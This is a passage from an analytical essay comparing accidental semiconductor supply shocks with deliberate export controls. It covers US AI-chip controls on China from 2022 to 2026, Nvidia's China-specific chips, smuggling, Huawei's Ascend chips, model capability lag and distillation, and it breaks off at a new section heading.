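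Buyers were also more willing to pay for a second source when the cut-off was deliberate. After the 1993 explosion, Dow left its resin plant shut because Sumitomo would soon resume production. By contrast, in August 2019 the South Korean government announced that it would invest 7.8 trillion won (roughly $6.5 billion) over seven years in domestic production of 100 materials and parts, including the three that Japan had restricted. Some of the private investment would have happened anyway, since the South Korean chemical makers' sales were already growing. But a government that has cut off supplies once can do so again, and a plant that protects against another cut-off is worth having even if it never sells more cheaply than the original supplier.

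A government can lift a deliberate cut-off much faster than a company can repair a damaged fab. China eased its ban after five weeks, while the Naka fab needed about three months to return to full capacity after its small fire in 2021. The quick easing helped less than it should have in Nexperia's case, because the ban and the Dutch order had set two parts of the company against each other. Philips and Renesas were trying to resume production of their customers' chips, but each half of Nexperia had reasons to withhold what the other needed.

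Makioka and Zhang conclude that a control imposed by one country has limited effect, because companies can change suppliers and move production. That holds for hydrogen fluoride, which firms in several countries could make, but much less well for extreme-ultraviolet photoresist. Six years later, South Korean companies still lagged in making this photoresist and over 90% of the country's supply came from abroad, according to SemiMedia, despite government money and some of the world's best chipmakers as customers. Samsung had another source in 2019 mainly because a Belgian plant outside Japan's licensing system already existed and was free to sell.

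## US controls on advanced chips for China, 2022 to 2026

For four years the US government has tried to keep Chinese AI developers from finding a good supplier not covered by export controls, as Samsung did in Belgium. It has restricted advanced chips, the machines that make them, the memory inside them and, since 19 November 2026, their use in data centres abroad.

Chinese developers have never been completely cut off. They have bought weaker chips legally, obtained better ones illegally, rented computing in other countries, and used Huawei's chips. Their best models have usually trailed the best American ones by several months. In late 2026 there are signs that the gap may widen, but American developers have also been making their models harder to copy, so the chip controls may explain only part of any change.

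### Four years of changing rules

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted named companies. It put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, so US suppliers needed a licence to sell to it, and in 2020 it extended the restriction to foreign factories that use American technology to make Huawei's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered all of China, restricting advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking machines.

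This table lists the main changes since then. Most entries come from the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and the rest come from the official rules.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First country-wide licence requirements for AI chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance limits that cover the chips Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
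| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking machine | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | None, because the government never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| August 2025 | Approval of H20 sales, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's much faster H200 | Looser |
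| November 2026 | Licence requirement for data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The December 2024 package restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data quickly. The package also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

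Trade talks explain some of the reversals. In May 2025 the United States required licences for sales of chip-design software to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. China's ban on Nexperia's exports ended in a similar way. Forecasting how long a control will last therefore requires forecasting the negotiations too.

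The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers data centres anywhere in the world but exempts the recommendation systems used by shops and social networks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, although American companies there are mostly exempt.

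A data centre needs a licence only if it supplies Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of computing, which according to Morrison Foerster means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For a single chip, this is roughly:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832, and 758 H200s reach the threshold. That is a small number for an AI developer, given that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips with the same score. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its chips between linked sites. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

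### Weaker chips for China

The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China. These had slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, but kept their processing power. Slow links matter most in training, when thousands of chips have to share their results. DeepSeek's engineers found ways to reduce the delays.

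The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023, about a year after the first rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but plenty of fast memory. This made it poor for training models but quite good for running trained ones (inference).

| Nvidia chip | Main period of legal sales to China | Total processing performance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
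| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 4,992 | Slow links |
| H800 | Early to late 2023 | 15,832 | Slow links |
| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | 2,368 | Little processing power |
| H200 | Mid to late 2026 | 15,832 | Older than Nvidia's best |

The processing power of the best chip that a Chinese company could legally import fell by 85% between 2023 and 2024 and fully recovered in 2026, a pattern unlike the recovery of any fab damaged by fire.

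Sales figures give a better idea of how much supply China lost. Nvidia reported that its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. But its revenue from everywhere else grew more than fivefold, so China's share fell from 21% to 13%. These figures include chips for video games, and some goods billed to China may have gone elsewhere. Even so, the controls seem to have slowed the growth of China's supply at first without cutting the total. A similar problem hurt carmakers in 2021, when fabs couldn't keep up with rising demand.

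### Who kept the H200 out

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under the conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026), Nvidia could send China no more than half as many H200s as it had shipped to US customers, an American laboratory had to test the chips first, and the sales could not delay deliveries to American buyers.

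Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200 chips for 2026, at about $27,000 each. The United States later approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), so the licences would have covered at most about half of the orders.

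Far fewer chips than that reached their buyers. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. In August China began approving imports case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, less than 5% of what Chinese companies had ordered.

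On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, but Beijing had been withholding approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure may be too high, because that many chips would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported selling in the quarter.

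If the reports are roughly right, the Chinese government blocked most of the H200s that Chinese companies went without in late 2026, so a study that attributed the whole shortfall to US controls would be wrong. The controls may still have been an indirect cause, since a government that has lost access to a product once has good reason not to depend on it again. South Korea paid for domestic chemical plants after 2019 for the same reason, but it didn't stop its chipmakers from buying Japanese chemicals in the meantime.

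### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

A stock of AI chips lasts much longer than a stock of neon, because a fab uses up its neon while a chip keeps computing for years, until it fails or newer chips make it too expensive to run. A developer that bought 50,000 chips before a rule still has nearly all of them a year later. It falls behind only as its competitors add more and better chips, so the formula for time to survive doesn't apply directly.

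Chinese buyers have had several chances to stock up. According to the Congressional Research Service, new rules take so long to write that companies can learn of them in advance, and the bureau has sometimes let sales continue temporarily under general licences. Since 2020, Chinese antitrust terms have also required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its AI chips.

Orders placed before a rule can be several times larger than the stock that buyers end up with. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion of that was for some 100,000 A800s due that year. The rest was due in 2024, and the October 2023 rule probably blocked much of it. In November 2023, Tencent said it had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. In early 2025, Chinese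 companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in three months, but Nvidia delivered only $4.6 billion worth in the quarter when the US imposed a licence requirement.

Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If the median is right and most of the chips were H100s, which have the same processing power as H200s, they could do as much computing as about 940,000 H20s. Smuggling may therefore have mattered a great deal for training, even if far more chips were imported legally. But the range is so wide that smuggling could also have mattered little.

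It was mostly legal for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad until November 2026. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted this, but the government announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule and took another 18 months to publish a replacement. There doesn't seem to be a reliable total for how much computing they rent this way. Some of them are very worried about losing access, which is the best sign that they rent a lot.

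### Huawei's chips

Chinese developers' main domestic substitute is Huawei's Ascend series. On paper, the Ascend 910C can do about 80% as many operations per second as an H200 and reads its memory about two-thirds as fast. That's close enough to be a real alternative, so the main questions are how many Huawei can make and how well the chips work in practice.

TSMC made many of Huawei's early Ascend processors in Taiwan. Huawei got around the controls by ordering them through other chip design firms. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Allen, 2025) reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million Ascend processors this way. Each Ascend 910C uses two of these processors, so 2 million would be enough for a million 910Cs if none failed during assembly.

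In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. A few months later, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Much of the difference may come from whether the estimates count chips assembled from processors TSMC had already made. If so, the high figure mostly measures how fast Huawei was using up its stock of those processors, and the low one is a better guide to how many chips it could keep making.

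Three things have held back production and use:

- **Yield**, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. That doubles output from the same machines, but it still means throwing away more than half the chips.
- **Memory.** SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out around the end of 2025. After that, it thought the Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply enough for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026.
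- **Software.** Most AI code runs on Nvidia's software, and moving it to another chip takes time and can fail. DeepSeek tried to train a successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips in 2025 and had to go back to Nvidia's for training, according to the Financial Times. It still used Huawei's chips for inference.

The memory limit came from the December 2024 controls, which suggests that restricting one input can hold back a whole product, as missing microcontrollers did in 2011. The rules still had a gap in September 2025, because CXMT itself wasn't on the Entity List and could buy American machines. These estimates are probably too low for late 2026, because Chinese production has had more than a year to improve since they were made.

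The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about as much processing power as Huawei's whole 2025 output by SemiAnalysis's estimate, and nearly four times as much by Kessler's. By keeping them out, Beijing gave up a great deal of computing power to leave more of the market to Chinese chipmakers.

### How much of the world's AI computing China has

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 500 large computing clusters. By March 2025, about 75% of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The data cover only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have good reasons to hide what they own, so China's true share could be quite different.

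The figure is also based on where the machines are, so a cluster in Malaysia used by a Chinese developer doesn't count as Chinese, although it helps Chinese AI as much as one in Beijing would. Even a perfect count of chips inside China would therefore have overstated how much the controls had hindered Chinese developers, at least until the remote-access rule.

### How far behind Chinese models are

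The result the US government cares about is the capability lag, the time between the first AI system reaching a level of ability and the first Chinese system reaching it. Estimates of the lag depend on how one measures ability.

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into a single index and compares when American and Chinese models first reached each level. *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) found that the lag had ranged from 4 to 14 months. One of the shorter lags ran from September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

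Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared American and Chinese models using ratings from a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The top American model's lead over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These ratings probably understate the gap, because many people ask easy questions that both models can answer. The percentages also can't be converted into the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

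Both methods compare publicly available models. Leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the lag between the best systems in each country may be longer than either estimate.

On these measures, Chinese models narrowed the gap somewhat in the first two years of the controls. The gap might have closed faster without the controls, so this doesn't prove that they failed. Epoch's average starts in 2023, after the first chip rule, so it can't be compared with an earlier trend, as Ericsson's market share could.

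### The evidence from late 2026

The controls seem to be hurting Chinese AI developers more in late 2026. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has been releasing major models about six months apart. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, is late with its flagship model. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

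Nine months would be a little above Epoch's average and well within its range, so it isn't strong evidence of a new slowdown. Z.AI's delay is hard to attribute to the remote-access rule, because data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February to get a licence, and AI models are often late for other reasons.

Moonshot's forecast is more informative because it concerns a specific loss, but a company that wants a licence for its data centre has some reason to exaggerate how badly it needs one. If each release were as close to the frontier as before, lengthening the gap between releases from six months to a year would add only three months to the average lag, because the average age of the company's newest model would rise from three months to six. The lag would grow by more if Moonshot also had less computing to train each model.

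### Distillation

Chinese developers have lost some access to American models while also losing access to American chips. A developer with access to a stronger model can use distillation, which means sending that model a large number of questions, recording the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. Distillation takes less computing power than learning by trial and error to produce such good answers, so it can make up for a shortage of chips.

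The practice is widespread. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it competes with these companies and supports strict chip controls, but it has the account records. American companies block Chinese users and look for suspicious patterns of questions. A wider crackdown has coincided with the new chip rule.

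The effect of the chip rule is hard to isolate because computing and distillation can partly replace each other. Suppose that losing either one alone would put a Chinese developer two months further behind, but losing both would put it six months further behind. The chip rule then accounts for two of the six months if we count it first and four if we count it second. We couldn't determine which figure is right even with perfect data on the lag.

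Comparing Chinese developers with others that trail the American companies might help separate the effect of chip controls from that of limits on distillation. Mistral in France, for example, can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, but American companies can stop it from distilling their models too. If Chinese developers fall behind Mistral as well as the Americans, chips are the more likely reason. Boehm and colleagues made a similar comparison after the Tohoku earthquake. The method works less well here because there are so few companies to compare and American companies may be stricter with Chinese users than with French ones.

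### The case that the controls work but leak

Supporters of the controls think they have slowed China down and would have slowed it more if the government had closed the gaps sooner. McGuire, who helped develop US technology controls at the White House and the State Department, told Congress in testimony on chipmaking equipment that such controls are among the country's most powerful tools in its competition with China (McGuire 2025, in *Export Control Loopholes*).

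The best evidence for this view is how Chinese buyers and officials behave. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies ordered 2 million H200s as soon as they thought they could get them. Beijing has also reportedly pressed Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which it would be unlikely to do if Chinese memory makers could already meet the need. Beijing asked for memory, which helps Huawei make its own chips, but then turned away finished H200s.

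There is also plenty of evidence that the controls leaked. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security reportedly approved licences for more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019, and the chipmaker SMIC, which joined it in December 2020. Some of the fabs that make Huawei's chips weren't on the list in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the controls removed only a small part of China's computing power because of leaks, a small effect on its models is weak evidence of what a tighter rule would do.

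### The case that they speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics argue that the controls have achieved little and given China a reason to build its own industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made limited progress in constraining Chinese AI and advanced chips but have "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said in May 2025 that US restrictions had cut the company's share of the Chinese market nearly in half. Huang was lobbying against the controls, but Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests he was right that Nvidia was losing share.

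The weak point in this argument is that China would have tried to replace Nvidia eventually even without the controls. In 2014 it set itself the goal of leading the world in chips by 2030, and it has subsidised the industry ever since. But the controls very likely made Chinese companies try harder. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to put up with Huawei's software while they could buy better chips from Nvidia, just as South Korean chipmakers had little reason to qualify domestic acid before July 2019.

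*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the most careful study of how companies responded. It identifies the American suppliers of every Chinese company added to the US export control lists and compares these suppliers with other American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China. Tariffs and political tension between the two countries should have hurt both groups, so the difference between them should reflect the listings.

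The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% relative to what overall market movements would have predicted. That was an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier, or $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks lent them less. Investment didn't fall significantly, which suggests the companies didn't think their long-term prospects had changed much.

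The suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers as well as listed ones, probably because they feared that the goods would be passed on. Over the next three years they found no replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies did better at finding replacements. They found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from their existing foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML, until the Dutch government restricted ASML's exports too. Nokia had likewise turned to Philips's other plants in 2000.

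This study has two limitations as evidence about AI chips. Its data end at about the time the country-wide rules began, so it mainly measures the effect of listing individual companies. It also covers suppliers of all kinds of goods, many of which had no other customers waiting. Nvidia did, and its total revenue nearly quintupled while China's share fell, because American companies were buying as many chips as it could deliver. It lost most on the H20, which it had designed for China and couldn't easily sell elsewhere. When the licence requirement took effect in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold chips and commitments.

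Makers of chipmaking machines were more exposed. US exports of these machines to China fell 38%, from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. But $1.7 billion of the $2.6 billion fall came in 2022, and the first country-wide rule did not arrive until October of that year. As with Ericsson's phones, much of the decline seems to have begun before the event usually blamed for it. The figures also exclude sales that American companies made to China through other countries.

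## What the cases share and where accidents differ from controls

The table puts the accidents side by side, with the three deliberate cut-offs at the end.

| Case | Share lost | Stock in hand | Forecast at the time | Recovery or substitution | Who lost ground, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging resin, 1993 | 50–60% of world supply | 1–2 months | Plant out for at least 6 months | Under 5 months | Small PC makers to large ones, by an unknown amount |
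| Albuquerque fire, 2000 | No good figure | No good figure | Full production within days | About 6 months for Ericsson | Ericsson, by 1.5–2 points of market share |
| Car microcontrollers (Naka), 2011 | 20% of world supply | About 70% of orders due by the end of May | Restart in under 6 months | Restart in under 3 months, full shipping capacity in over 6 | Renesas to other chipmakers |
| Silicon wafers (Shirakawa), 2011 | 20–22% of world supply | 1–2 months at memory makers | Full output by late June or July | Partial restart in 40 days | No clear loser |
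| BT resin, 2011 | About 50% of world supply | No good figure | Full capability in under 2 months | Ahead of expectations | No clear loser |
| Hard drives, 2011 | 29% of world shipments | Little in shops | 3 months to a year | Shipments about 1 year, prices 2 years | Western Digital to Seagate, briefly |
| Asahi Kasei audio chips, 2020 | No good figure | Some, stored at the plant | Reopening in about 6 months | Nearly 2 years for most chips | Asahi Kasei to rival chipmakers |
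| Texas freeze, 2021 | Nearly 5% of chips on large wafers (Samsung) | Under 5 days for the scarcest chips | Samsung down for a week | Over 1 month (Samsung) to 4 months (Infineon) | Carmakers to buyers of dearer chips |
| Naka fire, 2021 | No good figure | Under 5 days for the scarcest chips | Restart in a month, normal shipments in 100 days | Restart in a month, full capacity in about 3 | Carmakers to buyers of dearer chips |
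| Neon, 2022 | About 50% of chip-grade supply | About 2 months at the largest chipmakers | Possible shortages of chips from April | No known loss of chip output | Ukraine, probably to China |
| Helium, 2026 | About 30% of world supply | Until at least June at two Korean makers | Anything from no effect to serious constraints | New suppliers in under 5 months | Other helium users to chipmakers |
| Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | About 40% of South Korea's imports | No good figure | Other sources very hard to find quickly | Other sources within months | Japan to Taiwan, the US, China and South Korea |
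| Nexperia, 2025 | About 70% of its shipments | Honda stopped a plant after 24 days | Serious disruption to car production | Ban eased in 5 weeks, company still split a year later | Nexperia to other makers of power chips |
| AI chips for China, 2022 on | 85% of the best legal chip's processing power, 2023–24 | Chips that keep working for years | No agreed forecast | Incomplete after 4 years | Nvidia to Huawei in China |

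### What predicts a quick recovery

The share of supply lost predicts very little about the damage that follows. The world lost about half its supply of packaging resin in 1993, BT resin in 2011 and neon in 2022, and none of these losses seems to have cut chip output much. The Texas freeze and the Naka fire, both in early 2021, removed far less supply but helped stop car factories.

Spare capacity elsewhere is probably the best predictor of how severe a supply shock will be. In 1993 rival resin makers had idle plants, in 2000 other Philips fabs could make Nokia's chips, and in 2026 American gas companies had helium to sell to Taiwan and South Korea. In early 2021, by contrast, nearly every fab was full. Spare capacity only helps buyers who can get access to it, which Ericsson could not do in 2000.

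Specialised inputs are also harder to replace. Neon from China is the same gas as neon from Ukraine, so a chipmaker in a hurry may be able to qualify a new source in a month. A car microcontroller comes with its own software and safety tests, so in 2011 Toyota's suppliers had to wait for the Naka plant to restart even though other companies made microcontrollers.

A large enough stock lets a buyer keep producing until the supplier's plant is repaired. Buyers tend to hold little when an accident happens because their supplies have usually been reliable until then. *Contagious disruptions and complexity traps in economic development* (Brummitt, Huremovic and colleagues, 2017) models firms that have to pay for every spare supplier or stock of inputs. In one example, suppliers deliver only half the time, so a firm arranges three of them for a single input, which gives it a seven in eight chance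 of getting what it needs. When suppliers almost always deliver, the firm keeps no spares, and a single failure can spread to its customers.

In all the accidents, the producers kept their know-how. When Renesas rebuilt its Naka plant, its engineers were restoring a line they already knew how to run. Recovery could still be slow, and Asahi Kasei's customers waited nearly two years after its plant burned. But it is much slower when the buyer never had the know-how, as South Korean firms found with photoresist for extreme-ultraviolet machines.

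Fourteen cases are too few to separate these factors properly. An input that is easy to replace usually has several makers, so it is more likely that at least one of them has spare capacity.

### What larger studies find

The evidence on specialised inputs is better. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) studies 41 natural disasters in the United States from 1980 to 2013, each lasting under 30 days and doing over $1 billion of damage. Listed American companies have to report any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. The paper uses these reports to identify firms with a supplier headquartered in a disaster area, and compares their sales with those of firms whose suppliers were not hit.

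A disaster at one supplier reduced a customer's sales growth by 2 to 3 percentage points, even though the average supplier accounted for only about 2.5% of the customer's costs. For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. The next table splits suppliers in three ways, and in each split a disaster at a specialised supplier did at least about twice as much damage as one at a non-specialised supplier.

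| Test of whether a supplier is specialised | Fall in customer's sales growth, specialised supplier | Fall, other supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Its industry sells mostly differentiated goods | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| It spends a lot on research | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
| It has many recent patents | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |

Most of the falls in the last column could be due to chance. Specialised suppliers didn't suffer worse disasters than the others, so the difference probably arose because customers couldn't replace the specialised ones. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, as you would expect if a firm missing one part stops buying the rest.

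The losses were largest about a year after disasters that had lasted less than a month. The customers' sales didn't rise above normal later, so they had lost the business for good. If anything, these estimates are too low, because the study places each supplier at its headquarters and some plants were elsewhere.

Shipping records show the same split between specialised and generic inputs. According to Ferrari and Pesaresi, the economist Leandro Sanz found that US firms' shipments of specialised inputs fell by 73% in the month after a flood hit the supplier. Shipments of generic inputs hardly fell, because firms switched to other suppliers.

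Sanz (2024), in *Supply Network Fragility, Inventory Investment, and Corporate Liquidity*, also followed 895 American manufacturers after the flooding and found that most kept their flooded suppliers. Shipments from those suppliers picked up over the following year, with growth peaking at 41% in the tenth month, and the manufacturers held about 7% more inputs in stock over the next five years. Over a fifth of their inputs had only one supplier worldwide in the records, so many firms may have had no choice but to stay.

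The same study includes a test closer to an export control. In 2018 and 2019 the United States put tariffs, typically of 25%, on thousands of Chinese products, many of them advanced machinery and components. Importers had good reason to think the tariffs would last. Yet Sanz found no rise in their imports of these products from other countries in the year after each tariff, and firms with plenty of cash were no better at switching. The records cover only imports by sea, so they wouldn't show a switch to American suppliers. Unlike a ban, a tariff also leaves the old supplier available at a higher price. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a lasting disruption makes buyers of specialised goods switch within a year.

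### Short-run and medium-run losses

In Elliott and Jackson's model, a chip shortage costs ten times as much in the short run as in the long run. In the short run, prices are fixed, nobody can find a new supplier, and workers sit idle while their factories wait for parts. In the medium run, the part is still scarce, but its price rises and it goes to the buyers who make the most valuable products with it.

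Suppose 50 chips a day go into cars worth $30,000 each and 50 go into toys worth $30 each, and an accident removes 20 of the 100 chips. If both industries lose the same number of chips, the world loses 10 cars and 10 toys, worth $300,300. If the carmakers outbid the toymakers, it loses 20 toys, worth $600. When every product is worth about the same, bidding makes little difference, so the medium-run loss is about as large as the short-run loss.

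Buyers move from one stage to the next at very different speeds. Chipmakers short of helium reached the next stage almost at once because they could outbid nearly everyone. Carmakers in 2021 had to wait behind other companies' orders and could only choose which of their own models to build.

A Chinese developer can't legally bid for a banned chip, but it can still decide how to use the chips it has. It could reserve the best ones for training its next model and let its customers wait longer for answers. If developers do this, chip controls will limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best model.

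### Forecasts against outcomes

Observers mostly overestimated the damage from losing a material and underestimated the damage from losing a factory that made finished chips or drives. No fab is known to have stopped because of the feared shortages of packaging resin, neon and hydrogen fluoride, and the gloomier forecasts about helium also look wrong. The Albuquerque fab was expected to recover in days but took months, Samsung's Texas fab was expected to take a week but took more than a month, and Asahi Kasei's customers waited about four times as long as the company first suggested. Hard drive prices took at least twice as long to recover as commentators expected.

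The main exception is Renesas's Naka plant, which restarted three months early in 2011. Renesas made its first forecast before it knew how many people its customers would send to help with repairs.

Part of this pattern comes from who made the forecasts. The owner of a damaged fab usually gave the first repair date, often before inspecting the building properly, and had customers to reassure. Outsiders made most of the forecasts about materials. They could see what share of supply was lost and perhaps how much was in stock, but they could not easily tell how much less neon a laser could use, or how quickly a chipmaker would qualify a new supplier if the alternative was to shut down.

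Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate the damage from export controls. They will overestimate it if they count only the banned chips and miss adaptations such as DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow links between chips. Those who expect China to produce a full replacement by an announced date may be repeating the mistake of trusting Asahi Kasei's six-month estimate.

### Why famous cases mislead

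Famous accidents are a biased sample because people rarely write about a fire that made no difference. In the Ford study, for 61% of the supplier sites, a stoppage would have cost the company nothing. Business schools teach the Albuquerque fire because Ericsson later gave up making phones on its own, and would have little reason to teach it if Ericsson had found other chips. A list of well-known cases therefore makes accidents look more harmful than they usually are.

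The record probably also makes forecasters look more alarmist than they usually are. The neon and helium losses are well known partly because experts warned of disaster. If they had correctly predicted a minor nuisance, less would have been written about it.

Barrot and Sauvagnat avoid most of this selection bias by choosing disasters for their size and length, regardless of how customers fared. Their average of 2 to 3 percentage points is a better guide to a typical disaster than any case in the table.

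Unlike an accident, an export control cuts off something a government has chosen, and the government tries to choose something that hurts. Elliott and Jackson measure one country's power over another by how much damage it can do to the other country for each unit of damage to its own industry. That power is greatest when a small industry at home supplies a lot of valuable production abroad, as China's rare-earth magnet industry does. A control is therefore likely to resemble the worst accidents more than the average one, so the famous cases are more useful here than their bias toward severe accidents would suggest.

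### How controls differ from accidents

Unlike a damaged factory, an export control has no repair date, which is a reason to predict a longer loss of supply. The end of a control is also harder to predict because it depends on politics. China eased its ban on Nexperia's exports after five weeks, while Japan kept its rule on hydrogen fluoride for 44 months. Both changes followed deals between governments.

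Controls also leave the rest of the world's supply intact. Some of those chips still reach the target through smugglers or data centres abroad, so the target loses fewer chips than the rule covers. But its competitors lose none, and a chip that a Chinese developer can't buy may go to an American one. After the Thai floods, by contrast, nearly everyone who needed hard drives was short of them. For any given loss of chips, a control should therefore widen the gap between competitors more than an accident would.

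The seller's position affects how long a control lasts. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) models blocked shipping routes and finds that economies that mainly sell through a typical route lose more than twice as much, relative to their size, as those that mainly buy through it. Sellers have few other customers, while buyers can often find other suppliers. Nvidia, by contrast, has had American buyers for every chip it could make. A control that costs the seller little is easier to maintain, so this too points to a longer loss. Makers of chipmaking tools have fewer customers elsewhere, so they have more reason to lobby for an end to the controls.

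A control lengthens the loss because suppliers can't help the buyer recover the way equipment makers did at Naka in 2011, and because having several suppliers gives less protection than usual. *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience* (2026) points out that diversifying helps only as far as suppliers' output is independent. If two suppliers each have a 10% chance of stopping, independent accidents will stop both only 1% of the time, but the risk is 10% if one decision stops both. Chinese companies that had lost American suppliers could keep buying ASML's machines only until the Dutch government restricted those exports too.

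Advance warning softens the effect of a control, at least at first. A fire gives buyers no time to stock up, but Chinese companies rushed to order H20s before the United States restricted them, and the chips that arrived will keep working for years. The first year of a control should therefore look milder than the first year after an accident of the same size, so measuring only that year would underestimate the control's effect.

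Workarounds last longer after an accident than under a control. Once a buyer has found another source of resin, nobody tries to take it away. By contrast, the US government took only about a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the H800, and it has now restricted renting computing power abroad too. Losses under a control can therefore grow over time, whereas losses after an accident usually shrink.

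The effect of each new rule depends on what earlier rules already block. Veetil and Vemmarath found that closing several straits along the same route costs less than the sum of the costs of closing each alone, because the first closure already stops the ships. When the straits are on separate routes, the total cost is roughly that sum. Similarly, a ban on memory chips adds little if a ban on chipmaking tools already keeps Huawei from making processors. A ban on renting chips abroad adds more, because it removes computing power that import bans don't affect.

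Finally, the target of a control has a reason to build its own supply and usually a government willing to pay for it, as South Korea's was in 2019. That effort should shorten the loss in the long run but can deepen it at first, as when Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved. Know-how also takes time to develop even with funding, and the photoresist case suggests allowing well over five years for the hardest products.

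### Bans on chips and bans on tools

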